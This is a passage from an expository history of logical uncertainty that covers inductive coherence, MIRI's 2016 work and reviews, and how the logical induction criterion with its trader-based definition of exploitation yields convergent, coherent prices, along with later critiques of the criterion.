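- Mₙ(φₙ) + Mₙ(ψₙ) + Mₙ(χₙ) goes to 1 whenever all three sequences are quickly computable and T proves, for every n, that exactly one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is true.

The second and third conditions apply to new sentences each day, so M can't meet them by correcting its probability for each sentence once it finds a proof. The sums must approach 1 even if the proofs are far too long to find by day n.

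For example, let φₙ be any quickly computable sequence of theorems. Exactly one sentence in the triple φₙ, ⊥, ⊥ is true, and M's probability for ⊥ goes to 0, so Mₙ(φₙ) goes to 1. If φₙ and ψₙ are provably equivalent, comparing the triples φₙ, "not φₙ", ⊥ and ψₙ, "not φₙ", ⊥ shows that their probabilities approach each other. The third condition also extends to larger groups of sentences. The digit of π at position 10^(10^(10ⁿ)) is easy to name but infeasible to compute, yet M's probabilities for its ten possible values must add up to nearly 1 once n is large.

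The second condition helps ensure that probabilities go to 0 along a sequence of mutually exclusive sentences. Suppose no two sentences in a sequence φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, ... can both be true, and let ψₙ be "at least one of the first n is true". Each ψₙ implies the next, so Mₙ(ψₙ) converges. But ψₙ adds only φₙ to ψₙ₋₁, so the probability of φₙ has to go to 0. Constant sequences are quickly computable too, so M's probability for each fixed sentence converges, and the limits are coherent.

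All this concerns the day by which M must recognise a pattern, and puts no limit on how long M may take to calculate that day's probabilities.

In 2015, Scott Garrabrant described an earlier version of the condition, under the name "uniform coherence", in a series of forum posts called *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*. He didn't know at first whether any program could satisfy it, but he, Fallenstein and Demski developed a modified form of Demski's prior that does. The modified prior draws random Turing machines instead of sentences, treats each machine's output as a list of claims, and adds the whole list if it is consistent with the theory so far.

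This modification also fixes another fault in Demski's original prior. Soares (2016) explains in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* that the original gives probability 0 to all of PA's axioms being true together, because it treats the infinitely many induction axioms independently. A single short program can print all of them, so the modified prior gives PA a positive probability, as Soares and Fallenstein had wanted.

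On day n, the program that approximates the modified prior considers 2ⁿ randomly drawn machines, runs each for 2ⁿ steps and searches for contradictions with proofs of length up to 2ⁿ. Mₙ(φ) is the probability that φ is among the claims it accepts. The third condition holds for the following reasons:

1. One fixed machine prints "exactly one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is true" for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. As the number of draws grows, the chance that this machine is among them goes to 1.
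2. Everything it prints is a theorem, so the program could reject it only after accepting another machine whose claims contradict T. A long enough search exposes such a machine. For large n, the program therefore almost certainly accepts the sentence about φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ.
3. A machine that prints only φₙ needs little more than a description of the number n. Its chance on each draw is at least a constant times 1/n². For n = 20 that is a constant times 1/400, and there are about a million draws. The same goes for the other two sentences and for all three negations.
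4. Once a sentence and its negation have both come up, the consistency check lets in exactly one of them. Since the program has accepted that exactly one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is true, it accepts one of the three and rejects the other two. Their probabilities therefore add up to nearly 1.

For the second condition, suppose each sentence in a sequence implies the next. In any finished theory, its sentences are then either false up to some point and true from there on, or all false. For each of these cases, some machine prints the right pattern of sentences and negations. The program eventually accepts that machine, so its verdict on φₙ settles in each case, and the average over the cases converges. According to *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, the proof is mainly Fallenstein's.

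### Logical relations or frequencies, but not both

The three conditions don't mention frequencies. They require the ten probabilities for a digit of π to add up to 1, but Garrabrant and colleagues saw no reason to expect each to be near 1/10. Earlier priors had the same weakness. Hahn thought Demski's original prior came closest to being satisfactory, but found that it failed the 2013 workshop's condition about learning from statistics.

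In April 2016, MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* presented inductive coherence alongside an algorithm by Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor that learns frequencies. The algorithm uses the results of small computations to predict the results of larger ones. Soares explains that simply giving more weight to forecasters with better records fails when results arrive late. A forecaster might make a thousand predictions that all depend on the same unsettled fact, so one lucky guess would give him a thousand successes. The algorithm therefore scores forecasters on a sparse selection of independent predictions. If a forecaster makes the best possible predictions for some pattern of results, the algorithm's predictions converge to his.

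MIRI now had methods for making a reasoner respect logical relations and for making one assign 10 per cent probability to each possible value of an unpredictable decimal digit, but it had no method that did both. Neither method seemed to help with the other problem, and the two looked hard to reconcile.

That year the grantmaker Open Philanthropy asked outside experts and its own advisers to assess MIRI's papers. Its *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) include two external reviews and one internal review of the paper on inductive coherence. The first external reviewer asked why anyone should care about sequences in which each sentence implies the next. The paper's only answer is the result about mutually exclusive sentences. The reviewer also noted that the program's running time is doubly exponential in n, and suspected that a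 user could never work out how close the current probability is to its limit. The uncomputability proof confirms this, at least for a user who wants a method that works for every sentence. The second reviewer wanted natural examples in which the new algorithm did better than earlier ones.

The internal reviewer's objection is the most serious for anyone who wants to use such a reasoner. Inductive coherence allows a program to be certain of something it hasn't proved, as long as more computation would lead it to correct this. It therefore guarantees nothing about a system that computes for a fixed time and then acts.

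Soares accepted much of this. He agreed that the lack of natural examples was a weakness, and gave the positive probability for PA as the standard example. On running time, he replied that MIRI wasn't looking for practical algorithms, and that a doubly exponential program was progress because existing ideals of inductive reasoning were uncomputable. He agreed that research on how a fixed system behaves was worthwhile, but thought the machine learning community was better placed to do it.

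He also thought neither paper was particularly compelling on its own. He was interested because the simple methods for the two problems didn't fit together. Attempts to combine their advantages led to logical induction later that year.

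## How the logical induction criterion answered the question

The Dutch book argument sets too high a standard for a limited reasoner because the bookie may know any theorem, so the reasoner has to know them all. In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues limited the bookie instead. He must choose his bets with an efficient program, and he beats the reasoner only if he can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. A *logical inductor* is a reasoner whom no such bookie can beat. Garrabrant and colleagues designed their algorithm to satisfy just two conditions from the literature, computability and resistance to efficient Dutch books, and then proved that ten others follow, including coherence in the limit.

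### Prices, theorems and traders

Each day the reasoner announces a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence. The price of φ on day n, written Pₙ(φ), is also her probability for φ that day. She will buy or sell any number of shares of φ at that price, and each share is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise.

A *deductive process* is a program that outputs a growing list of theorems. By day n, for example, it might have listed every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. As in the valuation method described earlier, an assignment of truth values is *plausible* on day n if it obeys propositional logic and makes every theorem listed by then true.

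A *trader* is a program that outputs a trading strategy for each day n, in time polynomial in n. The strategy is a rule that turns the prices so far, including that day's, into a list of shares to buy and sell. The trader's cash and shares have a total value under each plausible assignment. The trader *exploits* the prices if these values, over all days and all plausible assignments, have a lower bound but no upper bound. The *logical induction criterion* is that no trader exploits the prices.

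Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 100, the most the trader ever risks is the $49.50 it has spent by day 99, when its shares might still be worthless. On day 100 each of its shares is worth $1 in every plausible assignment, which puts it $50 ahead, and it gains another 50 cents every day after that. The reasoner fails the criterion because the trader's profit grows without limit while its risk does not. If the reasoner had corrected the price soon after the proof appeared, the trader's profit would have been limited, and the criterion allows a limited profit of any size.

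The choice of polynomial time matters less than it may seem. The forum post *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* sketches a proof that if one keeps only a logical inductor's prices from days 2^(2ⁿ), even exponential-time traders can't exploit them. This is because a polynomial-time trader has enough time on day 2^(2ⁿ) to do an exponential-time trader's work for its nth day.

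### Finding prices that no trader can exploit

The traders' orders depend on the prices, and the prices have to take account of the orders. Self-reference can make it impossible to set a price that no trader can exploit. Let χ be a sentence that is true exactly if its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that buys χ below 50 cents and sells it otherwise will profit at any price, because χ is true whenever it buys and false whenever it sells.

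Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require traders to respond *continuously*, so that a tiny change in price changes an order only slightly. A trader that buys χ at 40 cents and sells it at 60 must have some price in between at which it does neither. If the reasoner faces a new sentence of this kind every day, her prices for them approach 50 cents and get so close that no efficient trader can reliably tell whether they are above or below it.

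The algorithm sets the prices for day n as follows:

1. It takes the first n traders from a list of all polynomial-time traders.
2. It makes a copy of each trader for every whole-number budget of b dollars, and scales down any trade that could lose more than the budget in some plausible assignment.
3. It combines the copies into one large trader, the trading firm, in which the kth trader with budget b has weight 2^(−k−b).
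4. It searches for prices at which the firm's trades for the day gain at most 2^(−n) dollars, whichever sentences are true.

The proof that such prices exist uses a rule that raises each price by the number of shares the firm wants to buy, or lowers it by the number it wants to sell, while keeping it between 0 and 1. Because the firm's trades change continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the firm buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't gain. The algorithm tries rational prices one after another until it finds some that are close enough.

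The firm's total gain is therefore always less than $1. Its members' combined losses, after weighting, are at most $2. The third trader, when given a budget of $4, has a weight of 1/128, so if its net worth reached $384, the firm would be at least $3 − $2 = $1 ahead, which is impossible. Every trader on the list has a similar upper limit on its net worth, so none exploits the prices.

### Coherence as a theorem

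The prices converge and are coherent because no trader can exploit them, so neither property has to be assumed.

If the price of φ never settled, it would keep crossing some gap, for example from below 40 cents to above 60 and back. A trader could buy a share whenever the price was below 40 cents and sell it when the price next rose above 60. It would gain at least 20 cents each time and never hold more than one share, so it would exploit the prices. The price must therefore converge to a limit, P∞(φ). (The actual proof uses a trader that buys and sells gradually, to satisfy the continuity requirement.)

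The limits satisfy each of the three coherence conditions, because a trader could exploit any violation:

- If PA proves φ but its price settles at 90 cents, a trader can wait for the proof and then buy a share every day. Each share is immediately worth $1, so the trader gains about 10 cents a day.
- If PA refutes φ but its price settles at 10 cents, a trader can wait for the refutation and then sell a share every day. It will never owe anything on them.
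- If PA proves that φ and ψ exclude each other, but their prices and that of "φ or ψ" settle at values that break the sum rule, a trader can wait for the proof and then repeat the bookie's trades from the Dutch book example every day.

There is a trader for every possible starting day, and the criterion fails if even one of them makes unlimited profits, so no trader has to work out when to start.

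By Gaifman's theorem, P∞ is a probability distribution over the complete consistent extensions of PA. It is also non-dogmatic, so it never gives probability 0 to a sentence φ that is independent of PA. If the price of φ fell towards zero, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25, another at 12.5 and so on. It would spend at most $1 in total, and the value of its shares would grow without limit if φ were true. That outcome always remains plausible because PA never refutes φ. The trader would therefore exploit the prices as the criterion defines exploitation, which the criterion rules out, even if the trader never collected any money.

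### What replaces coherence at finite times

Demski's prior also has a coherent limit. A logical inductor does better because it recognises patterns among theorems before the deductive process proves them.

Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but PA can't prove this in general. For each particular n, PA can prove it by running the program, which may take far longer than n days. The sentence "the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n" is nevertheless quick to write down. Garrabrant and colleagues' theorem on *provability induction* covers every quickly computable sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on:

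Pₙ(φₙ) goes to 1 as n grows.

If φₙ repeatedly cost less than 95 cents on day n, a trader could buy one share, wait for its proof, and then buy the next cheap one. It would gain at least 5 cents each time and never risk more than 95 cents. So the probability the inductor assigns on day n to the output for n being 0, 1 or 2 approaches 1 as n grows, even if the proof is years away. Similarly, for any quickly computable sequence of refutable sentences, the probability it assigns to the nth sentence on day n approaches 0.

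It may not know which of the three outputs is right. But exactly one of them is, and a second theorem shows that

Pₙ(output is 0) + Pₙ(output is 1) + Pₙ(output is 2) goes to 1.

If the three prices kept adding up to $1.10, a trader could sell one share of each, collect $1.10, and eventually owe exactly $1. The theorem holds for any fixed number of quickly computable sequences, provided PA proves for each n that exactly one of the nth sentences is true. Other linear relations work the same way. If exactly three of seven sentences are true each day, the seven prices approach a total of 3. All the conditions of inductive coherence follow from these results.

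The choice to check the nth sentence on day n is arbitrary. The even-numbered sentences of a quickly computable sequence also form a quickly computable sequence, so the inductor eventually recognises sentence 2n by day n. Similar reasoning applies to sentence n².

A sequence of sentences that PA can settle is *pseudorandom* with frequency p if the proportion of true sentences converges to p in every infinite subsequence that an efficient method can pick out, even a method that uses the prices. Another theorem shows that Pₙ(φₙ) converges to p when such a sequence is efficiently computable. If the price were repeatedly too low, a trader could keep buying shares, and a proportion p of them would pay out. The trader would limit its risk by waiting for earlier shares to be settled before buying many more.

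This gives the 10 per cent probability for digits of π that are far enough along. A polynomial-time trader can compute the nth digit by day n, so Garrabrant and colleagues use positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows too fast for any trader to calculate π out to those positions in time. If no efficient method predicts those digits, the inductor's price for "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. The ten prices for each digit also approach a total of $1, so one algorithm now did both things for which MIRI had needed separate methods in April 2016.

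The theorem also has a version for sentences whose truth values come in clumps. Suppose one sentence depends on whether a distant digit is even, the next ten all depend on another digit, the next hundred on a third, and so on. The proportion of true sentences so far may swing back and forth forever. If the digits are unpredictable, the inductor's prices still approach 50 cents, because this version uses only selections sparse enough for earlier sentences to be settled before many later ones appear.

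### What the guarantees leave out

All these results concern what happens eventually. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one even if every price is set to zero on day 23, because a trader can gain only a limited amount in one day. Early prices may also break simple rules of probability. On day 17 the inductor might price "φ and ψ" at 12 cents and ψ alone at 1 cent, even though "φ and ψ" can't be more probable than ψ.

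No one can calculate in general how long to wait for the probabilities to get close to their limits. The uncomputability proof already implied this for any program whose probabilities converge to coherent values, and Garrabrant and colleagues show that it holds for logical inductors even for theorems alone. Logical induction is therefore open to the same objection that Open Philanthropy's internal reviewer made to inductive coherence, about systems that compute for a fixed time and then act.

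Judging a reasoner's probabilities at one moment requires a different measure. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes one for language models: the largest profit a bookie could guarantee by trading at most one share in total across a finite set of statements whose logical relations are known. For the prices 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, this is 1/30, the same as the rate of incoherence calculated earlier. The measure also penalizes a model for giving different probabilities to the same statement in different wordings or languages. It can be applied today, but it detects only violations of relations that someone has already specified, whereas a logical inductor has to discover relations for itself.

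Logical inductors also lack Gaifman inductivity. The Sawin–Demski theorem shows that nothing computable with their other properties can have it. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, an inductor becomes nearly certain by day n that PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) symbols or fewer. But its probability for "PA is consistent" stays below 1 even in the limit. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) proves a related result, that several natural ways of assigning probabilities to arithmetical sentences produce probabilities that no formula of arithmetic can define, and so no program can compute. A logical inductor's limiting probabilities are definable in arithmetic, because computable prices converge to them, so they must violate at least one of the assumptions behind this result.

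The algorithm is also far too slow to be practical, since it searches through possible prices by brute force while simulating more and more traders. It can't be directed to concentrate on a particular problem, such as Goldbach's conjecture, so it doesn't provide the theory Savage asked for, which would account for the effort of thinking. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Ten years later, *Math for AI safety* (2026), an overview for mathematicians, presents it as one answer to the problem of logical uncertainty.

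### The coherent limit fails the criterion

By April 2018 a researcher writing as Diffractor had shown, in *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, that a trader can exploit any prices that never change. This includes the prices of a reasoner that announces P∞ every day from the start. No program could do this, but the definition of exploitation applies to any sequence of prices. The result counts against seeing P∞ as the ideal that a logical inductor imitates, even though the inductor's prices approach P∞.

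If the prices are incoherent, a trader can make the same profitable trades every day. If they are coherent, the trader can use an endless list of yes-or-no facts that the axioms don't settle. Exactly one of the 2ᵐ possible combinations of the first m facts is right, so the combinations' prices add up to $1 and at least one costs no more than $1/2ᵐ. The trader works through all the combinations for m = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Because the prices never change, each day it can sell yesterday's shares for exactly what it paid and spend $1 on the next combination, so it never risks more than $1. When it reaches the cheapest combination of ten facts, its dollar buys at least 1,024 shares, and with twenty facts, more than a million. The axioms never refute these combinations, so the trader's best possible net worth has no upper limit. With an actual inductor, the trader isn't guaranteed to get its dollar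 back each day, because the price may fall before it sells.

A perfectly coherent reasoner who knew every theorem would therefore fail the criterion, while one who priced every sentence at zero on day 23 could pass. The criterion constrains how prices move on the way to the limit, rather than measuring how close a reasoner is to coherence.

Diffractor concluded that the criterion is too strong. The criterion forbids profits that are certain whichever sentences are true, and P∞ allows none of these. But it also forbids pricing any sentence too low if it might be true, and P∞ breaks this rule only for infinite sequences of facts that no program could list. It seems harsh to call a reasoner irrational for that, especially as the trader gets its dollar back every morning and never makes any money. The result is therefore better evidence against this definition of exploitation than against coherence.

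Diffractor suggested two ways to weaken the definition. One would ignore unlimited gains that occur only in a set of assignments with probability zero. The other would require the trader's net worth to grow towards infinity in some assignment, rather than just reach higher and higher peaks. A commenter argued that P∞ would still fail under the second change. A trader could choose sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … such that the conjunction of the first n costs at most 2^(−n) dollars, and spend 2^(−n) dollars on each conjunction. It would get at least one share each time and spend $1 in total. If all the sentences were true together, its wealth would grow without limit and it would never have to sell. The commenter didn't work out the details of continuity. They also corrected Diffractor's example within PA, which treated some consistency statements as unrelated although one implies another, and suggested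 using self-referential sentences instead.

Later unpublished work, much of it by Sam Eisenstat, suggests that the choice of definition may matter little in practice. Some constant prices satisfy a weaker criterion, but they can't satisfy it for every deductive process because they ignore what the process publishes. Any general method of setting prices that does satisfy it for every process apparently also satisfies the original criterion.

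The average of two coherent assignments is always coherent, but *the set of logical inductors is not convex* describes two logical inductors whose average isn't a logical inductor. Each day has a new sentence that is true exactly if the first inductor prices it below 50 cents that day, so the first inductor's prices for these sentences approach 50 cents. The second is built so that traders can't exploit it even with enough time to calculate the first one's prices. Those traders can tell whether each sentence is true, so the second inductor's prices approach $1 for the true ones and zero for the false ones. The average is then about 75 cents for a true sentence and 25 cents for a false one. A trader can tell from the average price which sentences are true, buy those and sell the others, and gain about 25 cents each time. So if two reasoners who both satisfy the criterion pool their opinions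 by averaging, the result may violate it.
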